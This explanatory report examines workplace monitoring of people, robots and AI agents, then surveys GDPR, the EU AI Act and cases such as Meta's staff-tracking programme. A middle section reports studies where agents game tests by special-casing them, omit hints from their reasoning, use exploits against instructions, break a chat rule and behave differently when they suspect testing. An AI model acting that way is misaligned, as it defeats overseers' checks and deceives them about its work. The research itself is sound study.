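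Because Reddit users are usually anonymous, they can describe tactics they would never mention in an employer's survey, but their posts don't show how common those tactics are. Workers who are angry about a new tracking program are more likely to write about it than colleagues who hardly notice it, and nobody can check whether a writer has the job she describes. The interviews let the researchers ask further questions, but the people interviewed still weren't a representative sample of workers.

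### Five mechanisms

The mixed results are easier to understand as the product of several mechanisms, more than one of which usually operates at once.

| Mechanism | How the worker responds | Where it appeared | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Avoids conduct that the employer can detect | Restaurants, truck drivers' hours | Less of the detectable misconduct |
| Feedback | Uses the results to correct mistakes | Call centres | Better work, if the information is useful |
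| Loss of autonomy | Stops trying her own methods or feels less responsible | The Chinese factory, idea-generating tasks | Fewer improvements, possibly more cheating |
| Perceived distrust | Withholds effort she would have volunteered | The Zurich game | A drop towards the required minimum |
| Gaming of measures | Raises the number without doing what it stands for | Mouse movers, hurried truck drivers | Better figures, with little or no benefit |

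Deterrence has the best evidence from real jobs, including the restaurants and Nagin and colleagues' call-centre experiment. It works best if the employer can identify the specific act it wants to prevent. The hand-washing badges probably had some deterrent effect too, though they may mainly have reminded people to wash or shown them that management cared.

The evidence on feedback is less consistent. *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Employee Job Performance* describes a call-centre study in which call quality was better when assessments were closer together. An agent who is told promptly that she interrupts customers can stop, whereas a comment three months later is about calls she has forgotten. However, Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring with feedback correlated with lower job satisfaction (−0.31) and more stress (0.27). Without feedback, the correlations were −0.10 and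 −0.02.

That comparison isn't a fair test of feedback. All the samples without feedback came from laboratories. Of those with feedback, both that measured satisfaction and three of the four that measured stress came from workplaces. The difference could therefore reflect the workplace setting as much as the feedback. The content of the feedback probably matters as well. A picker can do little with a count of the 94 items she has collected, but learning that half her delays happen in one badly labelled aisle might help both her and the firm.

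Closer monitoring leaves workers less room for judgment. *Monitoring what and how* (Jeske and Santuzzi, 2015), a survey of 190 student workers, found lower job satisfaction and less attachment to the employer among those whose employers closely monitored their calls, chats or data entry. Giving staff more freedom while monitoring them may not make up for this. *Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary by Ethical Systems, an organisation that promotes research on business ethics, cites a study by Jensen and Raver (2012) in which self-management probably did not bring its usual benefits, such as greater trust, when surveillance continued.

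Managers lose autonomy too. Siegel and colleagues cite interviews and other studies in which supervisors felt they had to meet their targets even when this had bad side effects. The distributor's warehouse manager might know that a slower pace on Fridays prevents mistakes, but still have to explain every Friday's figures to head office.

Distrust and loss of autonomy are hard to tell apart in practice. A camera over a packing station limits what the packer feels free to do and suggests that her employer expects her to steal. The distinction still matters for remedies, because asking staff to help choose the camera's position might ease the feeling of distrust, but the camera would still limit what the packer feels free to do.

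Under the multitask model, workers game monitoring by shifting effort towards whatever the employer measures. In a study by Stanton and Julian (2002), cited by Siegel and colleagues, people concentrated on the monitored parts of their work and neglected the rest. Adding measures can help, but each one gives workers something else to attend to, and some valuable work, such as helping a new colleague, leaves no record.

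### Purpose, notice and a say in the design

Explaining monitoring, using it to help people and involving staff in its design are all sensible steps. Employers often hear that monitoring will do little harm if they take these steps, but the evidence for each one is weaker than that claim suggests.

Fairly good evidence suggests that telling workers about monitoring improves their attitudes toward it. Ravid and colleagues found that workers felt better about monitoring when the employer was open about it and collected less intrusive information, but openness didn't remove the extra stress of being monitored. A warehouse picker who knows how the scanner calculates her score may resent the monitoring less but still worry about her score.

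Research on the purpose of monitoring has produced conflicting findings. In the 2020 version of their analysis, Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring for appraisal or loss prevention was associated with worse attitudes (a correlation of −0.20). Monitoring for training and development was associated with better attitudes (0.20), but that estimate came from only three samples and its confidence interval ran from −0.26 to 0.61. Siegel and colleagues found too few studies of developmental monitoring to estimate its effect on satisfaction or stress. The two samples they had on performance showed no effect.

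Most of the other support comes from studies that ask people to imagine a situation. In one, *Does Electronic Monitoring Pay Off?*, by Siegel, König and Porsch, people found an employer less attractive and worried more about privacy when monitoring served to control staff than when it served to support them. An employer's stated purpose may reassure employees less than job applicants, because employees may have seen data collected for training later used in dismissals.

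For *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (2025), Siegel, König and Jörg asked 391 workers at 29 industrial organisations in Germany about 15 kinds of monitoring. The average worker reported between five and six. Workers in organisations with more monitoring reported more stress, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale for each extra kind. The survey found no link between monitoring and satisfaction or engagement.

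The researchers expected the link between monitoring and stress to be weaker where workers thought the monitoring helped them, where supervisors consulted their teams, or where the works council had influence. German works councils represent employees, and employers must involve them when introducing monitoring systems. None of these three factors made a clear difference to stress. In organisations where workers saw more of a helpful purpose in monitoring, additional monitoring was associated with lower satisfaction, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

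Consultation may still be useful. Workers with consultative supervisors were considerably more satisfied, whatever the amount of monitoring. The survey covered only 29 organisations, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and German law may already rule out the practices that consultation would otherwise prevent. Siegel, König and Jörg also cite two laboratory studies in which people reacted less badly to monitoring when they had a say in it or some control over it. They doubt that these results apply to firms where managers make the decision two or three levels above the people it affects.

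It probably matters whether employers use monitoring data to help workers or to punish them, but researchers have rarely varied this while keeping the rest of the job the same. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.25 between monitoring and satisfaction when workers had to reach a performance target, compared with −0.08 when they didn't. The first figure comes from two samples totaling 120 people. Thiel and colleagues found that monitoring reduced people's sense of responsibility less when they thought their employer treated them fairly. In Nagin and colleagues' experiment, the people who took advantage of fewer audits were mostly those who felt badly treated. Both results suggest that how an employer treats workers in general matters more than what it announces about the software.

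The distributor could run its own trial before timing all its pickers. It might start with a randomly chosen half of the teams and, after six months, compare their output, damage reports, sick leave and resignations with those of the other half. The trial could reveal a large effect, such as the one in the Chinese factory. It would probably miss the average effect on stress, because detecting a difference that small takes roughly 320 people in each group, and more once the influence of team members on one another is taken into account.

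## Whether the findings about humans apply to artificial workers

If the distributor hangs a notice reading "This area is monitored" above a packing bench, the packer may take more care, feel insulted, or both. R-27, a warehouse robot that follows a fixed program, can't read the notice. If the distributor adds the same sentence to the instructions of CS-014, its customer service agent, the sentence becomes part of the text from which the agent's model generates its next action. The notice can therefore change the agent's work even though the agent has no wage to lose.

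The five mechanisms that help explain how monitoring affects people carry over to machines unevenly.

| Mechanism | Robot with a fixed program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | No counterpart | Notices reduce cheating in some tests and barely matter in others |
| Feedback | Sensors correct each movement, but people have to correct the program | Works within a task, and lasts only if somebody saves it |
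| Loss of autonomy | Limits restrict it without discouraging it | Probably the same, though the evidence is thin |
| Perceived distrust | No counterpart | No direct test; a manager's tone made no large difference to stated attitudes |
| Gaming of measures | Enters through tuning or training | Has the clearest evidence of the five |

### Robots with fixed programs

R-27 drives the same way whether or not anyone reads its telemetry, so the distributor can't make it more careful by watching it or less willing by distrusting it. R-27 also doesn't experiment with routes, so it doesn't need privacy to try out better ones.

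Feedback does have a counterpart in robots, and in one respect a robot handles it better than a person. Its controller compares the wheels' actual speed with their intended speed many times a second and corrects any difference. But the robot doesn't learn from these corrections. If R-27 slips at the same spot every Tuesday, somebody has to read the log and then change the map or mop the floor.

Gaming arises when people tune or train a robot to score well. OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned from people's judgments of short video clips. It was supposed to grasp objects, but because the training rewarded whatever looked right on the screen, the robot put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

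### Telling an agent that someone is watching

Researchers can test deterrence in an agent by adding one sentence to its instructions. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 short programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly because one of the automatic tests required a wrong answer. The agent could pass only by cheating, in practice by writing a special rule for that test.

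Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks when its instructions mentioned no observer. It cheated on 8 when the instructions said an AI reviewer would read the transcript, on 6 when they said a person would review the work, and on 6 when they added only "This session is recorded." The notices didn't noticeably reduce its success on 30 ordinary versions of the tasks. It passed 28 or 29 with or without a notice, although a sample that small can rule out only a large drop.

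Telling the agent not to write special cases to make tests pass, without mentioning an observer, reduced cheating more than any of these notices did, to one task in 60. That is hard to reconcile with Shapiro and Stiglitz's account of deterrence, in which a rule doesn't deter people unless there is some chance of detection. Ghosh also gave the agent a second workspace and told it, falsely, that nobody recorded what happened there. A dishonest clerk who feared only detection would have cheated there. In this version, Sonnet cheated on four of the 60 tasks, but never in the second workspace. The notices may work mostly by reminding the agent of a rule, though the data can't separate this from the effect of expecting to be caught.

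The study is a preprint by a single author, who also built the recording tool it relies on. Nearly all its evidence on notices comes from one model. Two other Claude models cheated on fewer than 3% of the impossible tasks, so there was little cheating for a notice to prevent.

Broader studies have found weaker effects. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents running on seven models into teams of three and gave them similar impossible tasks and a shared chat. They told half the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat. About 59% of the agents in those teams cheated, compared with 64% in the others. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison as a main test, and the notice was about the chat rather than the code.

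The notice was meant to keep agents from discussing their tasks in the chat, which their instructions forbade, but 6.3% of the agents told about an auditor did so, compared with 3.2% of the others. Most of these posts reported the broken test, and some were addressed to "the team lead". Perhaps mentioning a human reader made the chat seem like a way to reach someone.

For some models, a notice made no difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time, with or without an auditor. Sonnet 5.5 never cheated here, though it had cheated on more than a third of Ghosh's tasks, so a model's cheating rate evidently depends heavily on the task and the wording. Another agent's example affected some models more than the auditor did. Among agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 78% cheated when a scripted teammate stayed silent, 98% when the teammate said it had cheated, and 45% when the teammate said it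 had reported the fault.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether models disclose hints they are given, rather than whether they cheat. It planted misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. Across 11 models, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time normally and 21.8% of the time when models were told that their reasoning was monitored, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Directly instructing models to report hints raised the figure to 100%, but it also made them less accurate, and in a separate check they reported hints in 68% of questions that had none.

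A notice takes the distributor almost no effort, so it may as well try one. A specific instruction, such as "Close the ticket only after the accounts system confirms the credit", would probably help more because it gives CS-014 a step to follow. Neither would have stopped CS-014 from crediting the wrong branch of Harbour Dental, because that was a mistake rather than a shortcut.

### Feedback, autonomy and distrust

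An agent can use feedback immediately. If the accounts system rejects a credit because the order number is wrong, CS-014 can look the number up and try again. But the correction is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves it, whereas a picker who learns that she has been misreading a label will probably still remember a month later.

Feedback that gives no reason works poorly for both humans and agents, and with agents it may do harm. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested several kinds of pressure on coding agents. They found that the only kind that increased cheating was telling the agent it had already failed repeatedly. An auditor's review of the agent's file changes had only weak effects.

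The loss of autonomy is harder to compare. Workers in the Chinese phone factory hid their better methods because explaining them to a manager was a nuisance, and CS-014 has no such reason to hide one. If a monitor blocks every unusual tool call, the agent may never find a quicker way to trace an order, but because it was blocked, not because it was discouraged. Nobody seems to have run a version of the curtain experiment with agents, in which a firm stops inspecting how they work and counts only correct results.

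Being distrusted made some people in the Zurich game put in less effort. As far as anyone knows, an AI agent has no goodwill to withdraw, but its output could still get worse if its instructions read like those of a bad employer. The best-known experiment on how agents respond to their treatment comes close to testing whether this happens.

### Overworked agents and their opinions

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen describe the experiment in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, published by Hall's research lab, Free Systems. They told each agent it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had it summarise a technical document. They ran 3,680 sessions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things.

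- **The work.** Half the agents received clear comments and quick acceptance. The other half had adequate work rejected for five or six rounds, with no explanation beyond the statement that it still didn't fully meet the requirements.
- **The pay.** Agents learned that the four workers had received equal credits, or unequal ones based on performance, on a coin flip or on a preference for a human-operated system.
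- **The manager.** The manager was either respectful or curt.
- **The threat.** Half the agents learned that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced".

That makes 32 combinations, with an average of 115 sessions each. Afterwards the agents answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7 and wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

Agents that had done the repetitive, rejected work questioned the legitimacy of the system more. The average shift was about 2% to 5% of the scale, or at most roughly a third of a point. The largest standardised effect, in Sonnet, was about −0.6. At that size, in a random pair of sessions, one of each kind, the agent with the repetitive work would express less faith in the system about two times in three. A shift of a third of a point can produce an effect that large only if a model's answers vary little between sessions.

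Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and unions, but the other two models did not. Pay and treatment had no large effect on any model's attitudes.

In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote short notes for future instances of themselves, and new agents read these notes before doing the easy version of the work. The new agents that read notes from the repetitive condition gave more critical answers on average, although their own work had gone smoothly. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. The researchers call the follow-up preliminary, but it gives the distributor another reason to limit agents' saved notes to facts in fixed fields.

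The experiment didn't test surveillance, so it provides no evidence about it. It also measured agents' survey answers, not whether their summaries got worse. The repetitive condition combined repetition, unexplained rejection and a longer conversation, any of which might have caused the shift.

The researchers suggest that the agents were in a sense role-playing. Models learn from human writing, including complaints about bad jobs, so a conversation that resembles a bad job may lead them to write like people who have had one. Some of the agents' writing also showed signs that they had recognised they were in a study. Subhamoy Maitra, a computer scientist writing in The Wire, argues that a model trained mainly on management literature might just as easily praise productivity. He also notes that the work doesn't seem to have been peer reviewed.

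Press accounts emphasized harsh treatment more than the results support. The researchers attribute the agents' shift to the work itself, and the threat of replacement was one of the experimental conditions. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) described "mistreated" agents under "increasingly harsh conditions". Futurism described a job that became "increasingly untenable" and mentioned warnings about errors. A reader of these accounts could easily conclude that threats had turned the agents against their employer.

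No independent team appears to have published a replication. *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the results in February, so the experiment that ThePrint calls a May 2026 study is the same one. Hall still wants to find out whether such attitudes affect what agents do, according to *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026).

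The distributor could test that by sending CS-014 a mixture of fresh tickets and tickets on which a program has already rejected several drafts without giving a reason, then comparing how often it solves the customer's problem in each group. If it usually solves 88%, about 800 tickets of each kind would probably be enough to detect a fall to 83%. At 250 tickets a day, the trial would take about a week.

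### Cheating without frustration

There is much stronger evidence of gaming in agents than of distrust. Truck drivers who speed to beat the electronic log are usually under pressure, but an agent doesn't seem to need pressure to cheat. In 16 of the 55 cases of cheating that Ghosh examined for timing, the model wrote the special rule into its first version of the program, before any test had failed. A run of earlier failures did not distinguish the sessions with cheating from the others. Ozer and Nti got a different result, perhaps because they described past failures in the instructions instead of waiting for real ones.

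Agents given the same opportunity to cheat don't all take it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, summarises research at Google DeepMind in which a large group of mathematics agents had access to an exploit. About 9% used it against their instructions, and another 5% joined in after first holding back. Some 24% refused and raised the alarm, and 62% never noticed. An employer that watched only a few of those agents could have badly misjudged the group.

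Agents also differ from people in what they admit when asked. An office worker who uses a mouse jiggler is unlikely to own up when her manager asks. In Ghosh's tests, Sonnet and a larger Claude model did not mention their special rules unprompted in any of 52 cases. When the same models and a smaller one had to write a final report, they disclosed the rule in all 55 cases examined. The request encouraged candour by asking for "anything they should know", and agents that expect a less welcoming reader might leave things out. Still, the distributor could end every ticket with a similar question at little cost and compare the answers with the accounts system.

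### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested without being told. Anthropic's tools found signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of evaluation transcripts, according to Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger*. An agent that does well in an employer's trial may therefore behave differently on ordinary work.

Awareness of being tested doesn't change a model's behavior in a predictable direction. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) describes experiments that strengthened or weakened the internal signs of test awareness in three models. The effect on compliance with harmful requests depended on the model and the task. Models sometimes complied more when they treated the situation as a test, possibly because complying seemed to have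 no real consequences.

Researchers often compare this with the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to behave differently when they know they are being studied. The comparison is useful but limited. People at work nearly always have some idea of whether their manager might be watching, but *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) argues that a model whose instructions never mention an observer has no belief about one either way. That seems right for some tasks, but the Mythos figure suggests that other details can lead a model to consider whether it is being observed.

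A change under observation may also be superficial. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 and varied what the instructions said about observers. Vocabulary broadened by 24.9% over a debate when the agents were told that university researchers were evaluating them, and by 20.6% when they were told nobody was, but that gap was too small to be reliable. The only clear difference in vocabulary was between agents told that researchers were evaluating them and agents told that they had an audience that wasn't evaluating them. The arguments were much the same whatever the agents were told. At the distributor, an effect like this might make CS-014's letters more formal without making its credits more accurate.

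Free Systems has announced a more direct test, in which some models learn that others will publish and review their reasoning, but its announcement gave no results. Until better evidence arrives, a perfect score on replayed complaints justifies returning CS-014 to real tickets only under monitoring.

### Whether monitoring can wrong a machine

Nothing so far settles whether monitoring could be unfair to the machine. An employer who reads a clerk's private messages may wrong her even if she never finds out and her work doesn't change. A robot or an AI agent could be wronged in a similar way only if it had interests of its own.

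Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that robots are not persons and should have no such standing. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own. People design robots, choose their goals and decide how they behave, so people remain responsible for what robots do. She worried that treating machines as companions or colleagues would draw time and concern away from human beings and let manufacturers and owners shift blame onto a product.

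If Bryson is right, the distributor can log everything R-27 and CS-014 do without wronging either of them. Cost and the interests of the people in the records still limit how much it should record. Bryson also thought people should avoid building machines to which they would owe anything, so on her view a vendor that made an agent plead for its privacy would create a needless problem.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024), however, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that either property might be enough to make their interests matter morally. Robust agency is, roughly, the ability to set and pursue goals through planning, reflection and reasoning. The paper does not claim that today's systems are conscious. It recommends that AI companies acknowledge the issue, start assessing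 their systems and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. Its argument might apply to future AI agents, but robots with fixed programs are not serious candidates.

Even an agent with interests might not have an interest in privacy. People need privacy partly because they have a life outside work, can feel shame, and may face retaliation for what an employer learns. CS-014 has no private life or medical history to keep from its employer. If a later agent could suffer, being recorded might trouble it far less than the work itself, or than what people did to it because of the records.

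Monitoring might even protect an AI agent. England has required cameras in slaughterhouses since 2018, because animals can't report cruelty and inspectors can't always be present. Records of an agent's work could similarly show whether a firm was putting it through thousands of pointless rejections, or whether it repeatedly entered states that researchers had linked to distress. On this view, an employer that kept no records would struggle to know whether it was doing harm. An employer that did keep them would have to limit their use, since the same records could help someone find the most effective way to pressure the agent.

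It is hard to know what would count as a sign of distress in an AI agent. One of the Gemini agents in Hall's follow-up advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". A manager would have good reason to talk to a warehouse picker who wrote that, but it is weak evidence of feeling when it comes from a model trained on millions of human complaints. Long, Sebo and colleagues warn against taking such statements at face value. They rely more on whether a system has features that are important in theories of consciousness and agency, but a distributor that rents its model can't examine those features.

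Under both views, the distributor could keep its traces for now. The views differ on easy precautions, such as sparing CS-014 a run of meaningless rejections. Bryson's argument gives no reason to do this except that the rejections waste money. Long and Sebo's adds a small reason, which would become stronger if the evidence about such systems did. Under either view, the distributor can already harm the interests of the supervisor and the clinic's staff, who appear in those traces.

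## Laws on machine records and on the people who appear in them

When CS-014, the distributor's customer service agent, dealt with a clinic's crushed gloves, its trace included the name of the supervisor who approved the credit, so anyone who can read the trace can check how quickly she works. The same file can be subject to laws that require employers to keep such records and laws that limit what they may keep.

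### Colleagues in the machines' records

An agent's trace includes whatever people type to the agent. Suppose a clerk writes at 22.15, "Finish the Harbour Dental letter for me, I'm at the hospital with my son." The agent needs only the first half of the message, but the trace keeps all of it. The distributor now has a record of her son's hospital visit and evidence that she was working late. A month of her messages would show roughly when she starts work, has lunch and stops.

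Robots record people who never gave them an instruction. If each of the 40 warehouse robots makes 20 hard stops a day and saves a clip of each one, together they save 800 clips a day. If 50 pickers work in the aisles and each clip shows one of them, the average picker appears in 16 clips a day.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, information counts as personal data if someone could reasonably use other records to work out whom it concerns. A robot's records can therefore be covered even if they don't include a worker's face or name. For example, the log of R-27, one of the robots, may show that somebody was in aisle F at 10.40, and the scanner log may show who picked an item there at 10.39.

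### A security log and an appraisal

Suppose the distributor logs approvals to detect stolen accounts. Each entry includes the supervisor's name, her device, and the times of the request and the answer. Ruth Callan, the customer service manager, is preparing the yearly appraisal of Moira Tait, the returns supervisor. Callan asks the IT department how long Tait takes to answer requests. Tait's average is 11 minutes, compared with 7 for the other supervisors.

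Tait's average of about 11 minutes per request is correct but misleading. She receives 20 requests a day. Seventeen wait six minutes each, but three arrive during her lunch break, when nobody covers for her, and wait 40 minutes each. She answers faster than her colleagues' average when she is at her desk, but the log does not record when she is at lunch.

If the distributor is in the EU, the GDPR requires it to collect personal data for a stated purpose and not to reuse the data in an incompatible way. Britain has kept much the same rules. Whether a new use is compatible depends on how closely it relates to the original purpose, the setting in which the firm collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and any safeguards. Supervisors who think the log protects their accounts wouldn't expect it to affect their pay, so using it for an appraisal would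 probably be incompatible.

The distributor could introduce a separate measure for future use if it can justify one, such as the share of requests that a supervisor answers within an hour while on duty. It can use the log for security investigations. If the log showed Tait's account approving credits at three in the morning from an unfamiliar device, the distributor could investigate, even if that led it to discipline her for sharing her password.

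The IT department can refuse Callan's request, but she also owns CS-014 and can read its traces, which contain the same times. The firm could show owners a version that replaces the supervisor's name with "approver" and rounds the time to the nearest hour. An investigator with a stated reason could still open the exact entry. But Callan knows the rota and could often guess who approved a credit, so the firm also needs a rule against using traces in appraisals. Tait has a right to a copy of the data about her. The firm would normally remove customers' details from the copy.

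The distributor has to tell the people in the log before reusing it, even for a compatible purpose. A useful notice would name the log and state what it records, who reads it, why, and for how long. Tait would learn almost nothing from a line in the staff handbook saying that the firm "may use system data for business purposes". Notice doesn't make an incompatible use lawful, and a consent form signed by Tait usually wouldn't either, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employers.

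The GDPR doesn't set a retention period for such a log, but the firm may keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires. If its security staff discover nearly all stolen accounts within 90 days, they could delete the names after that, and Callan's request in November would reach back only to August. The firm would also have to delete any spreadsheet that IT had already sent her. If Tait disputed her appraisal, however, the firm would need to keep the relevant entries until the dispute ended, since they are her best evidence about the lunch hour.

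### Recording staff to train machines

The distributor collected the data about Tait as a by-product of monitoring an agent. Other employers have deliberately recorded people working in order to train machines to do the same work.

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. According to internal memos seen by Reuters and described in iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, Meta's AI models struggled with things like dropdown menus and needed examples of people using them. A spokesman said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance, and that safeguards protected sensitive content. Meta was also preparing to lay off 10% of its workforce.

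Meta's employees couldn't opt out of the programme at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against it, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*. They feared the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details. In June Meta let them pause the software for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. Then an engineer found that people across the company could open the recordings, which reportedly included private conversations. Meta halted the programme on 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. In mid-September it was still suspended but not cancelled, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said the programme would be optional if it resumed.

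Meta promised not to use the recordings for appraisals, and none of these reports shows that it broke that promise. But it failed to control access to the recordings, and the promise offers employees little protection if their managers can read their keystrokes anyway.

It isn't clear what Meta gained from the data. A manager said in July that the company had not used it to train its latest models, while Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff that the data had been more useful than expected. NDTV cites Business Insider for both statements. Both could be true if, for example, Meta used the data in tests or for unreleased models.

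Employers have also started recording physical work. *This South Korean hotel worker is training a robot* (Kim, 2026) describes about ten members of the food and beverages team at Lotte Hotel Seoul who do their jobs with cameras strapped to their bodies. About once a month, one of them, David Park, wears cameras on his head, chest and hands while he folds napkins and wipes glasses. The recordings go to RLWRLD, a South Korean start-up developing AI software for robots. RLWRLD collects similar data from warehouse workers at the logistics company CJ and from staff at the Japanese convenience store chain Lawson.

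After converting the workers' footage into a form that machines can read, RLWRLD's engineers repeat the tasks themselves, wearing cameras, headsets and motion-tracking gloves to record details such as their joint angles and how hard they press. If the engineers' recordings supply most of the detail, a company that works this way might be able to delete the workers' footage fairly early.

Park thinks humanoid robots might take over 30% to 40% of the behind-the-scenes work of preparing for an event. Kim Seok, policy director of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, warned that using robots widely could cut off the supply of skilled workers, and urged employers and the government to involve workers in decisions about AI.

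Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, India, told NPR that the factory had made her wear a camera three times without explaining why (*These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, 2026). She learned from the reporter that the recordings were for training robots. This is one worker's account, but it illustrates a gap in any rule that requires an employer to disclose only that it is recording, because a worker can know about the camera without knowing what the recordings are for.

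The timing of the notice matters more for training a model than for most other uses. If the distributor wrongly used Tait's response times in an appraisal, it could withdraw the appraisal and delete the spreadsheet. But if a vendor had trained a model on her recorded work, deleting the recordings wouldn't remove what the model had learned from them.

### Monitoring software that passes data on

Employers may not know where their own monitoring software sends data. For *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data*, researchers at Vanderbilt, Northeastern and the University of California at Berkeley tested nine widely used products, according to ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026). Northeastern University explains that they signed up as an employer, set up the software for workers, logged in as an employee and captured everything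 the websites and apps sent to outside companies.

All nine products shared identifying details, such as names, email addresses and employers, with other companies. *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) counts 121 instances of this, with recipients including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the mobile advertising company AppLovin. Of these, 76 involved managers' accounts, so the software shared data about managers as well as the workers they monitored. Only two vendors named any recipients in their public documents, and both lists were incomplete.

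The products also sent information about workers' online activity, such as the pages they visited and the devices they used, to 145 outside web domains in total. Each product contacted between 14 and 54 of them. Three of the nine products could collect a worker's location at any time, possibly after she had clocked out.

The tests detected data leaving the products but not what the recipients did with it. Some recipients, such as the payment company Stripe, may have needed the data to provide a service. One company can also own several domains, as Google owns google.com and googletagmanager.com. A count of 145 domains doesn't support ABC News's description of "hundreds of outside data brokers and technology companies".

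The distributor could run a similar test before buying a tool to monitor its agents. It would invent a supervisor with her own email address, have her approve a few fictitious credits, and record where the tool sent her details. A test with real traces might send a clinic's complaint to an advertising company.

### Records that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logging for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems intended to recruit people, to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, to assign work according to a person's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. The vendor must build these systems to automatically record events that could reveal a risk or help people monitor the system's operation. The vendor and the employer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months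 unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

An employer that uses a high-risk system must also follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to carry it out, and monitor how the system performs. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must tell workers and their representatives before it starts using such a system on them.

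These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the employment uses above and other listed uses. For AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts, they now apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

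The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which covers robots, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will have to design machines that collect evidence of any intervention, authorised or not, in software that matters for safety. The machines must be able to keep a log of these interventions and of new versions of their safety software for five years after each upload. If a software-based safety system has "self-evolving behaviour", which roughly means that it learns, it must also record data about its safety decisions and keep it for a year.

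| Record | Applies from | Minimum period | Would cover | Would not cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in a high-risk employment system | 2 December 2027 | Six months | An agent that gives pickers routes according to their individual speed | CS-014, which answers complaints |
| Interventions in a machine's software and new versions of its safety software | 20 January 2027 | Five years | A robot of a model first sold after that date | R-27, in service since 2024 |
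| Safety decisions of a self-evolving system | 20 January 2027 | One year | A new robot that learns when to brake for people | A new robot whose safety system follows fixed rules |

The AI Act therefore does not require logging for most office agents. Nor does it require logging for the distributor's riskiest tasks, those that move money or change medical orders, because the high-risk list is mainly based on effects on people's rights and safety in particular fields, not the size of a firm's losses. Tax and accounting rules may still require the firm to keep the record of a credit for years. The GDPR applies to the traces whether or not the agent is high-risk.

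An agent can become high-risk when someone uses it for a new purpose. If Callan asked a general-purpose agent to rank the supervisors by response time, she would be using it to evaluate workers. An employer that changes a system's intended purpose in this way may take on the vendor's duties, including technical documentation and risk management, in addition to its own. An agent that only performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting holiday requests by date, can fall outside the high-risk category unless it profiles people.

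R-27 could lose its exemption if a firm substantially modifies it, because that firm can then become its manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation. Replacing a worn wheel wouldn't count, but new software that changed how the robot detects people might. The AI Act may also apply to AI that performs a safety function in a robot, but lawmakers negotiated over the overlap between the two laws in 2026, so a buyer should ask the manufacturer which rules it is following. The purchase contract should also say where the robot stores these logs and who can read them, since the regulation mainly covers how the manufacturer designs the machine.

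### European limits on recording people

The best-known European case on warehouse monitoring concerns handheld scanners like the ones the distributor's pickers use. In December 2023 the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large warehouses in France, €32 million. The CNIL objected to three indicators that the company calculated from its workers' scanners:

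- One flagged an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- Another recorded when a scanner was inactive for ten minutes or more.
- The last recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The regulator accepted that Amazon had to manage a warehouse with tight deadlines, but considered it excessive to measure interruptions so precisely that workers might have to justify every short break. It also objected to Amazon keeping all the data and the resulting statistics for 31 days, because it thought real-time data and weekly totals would be enough to plan the work and assess staff. The regulator further found that Amazon had informed temporary workers poorly and that its video surveillance had weaknesses.

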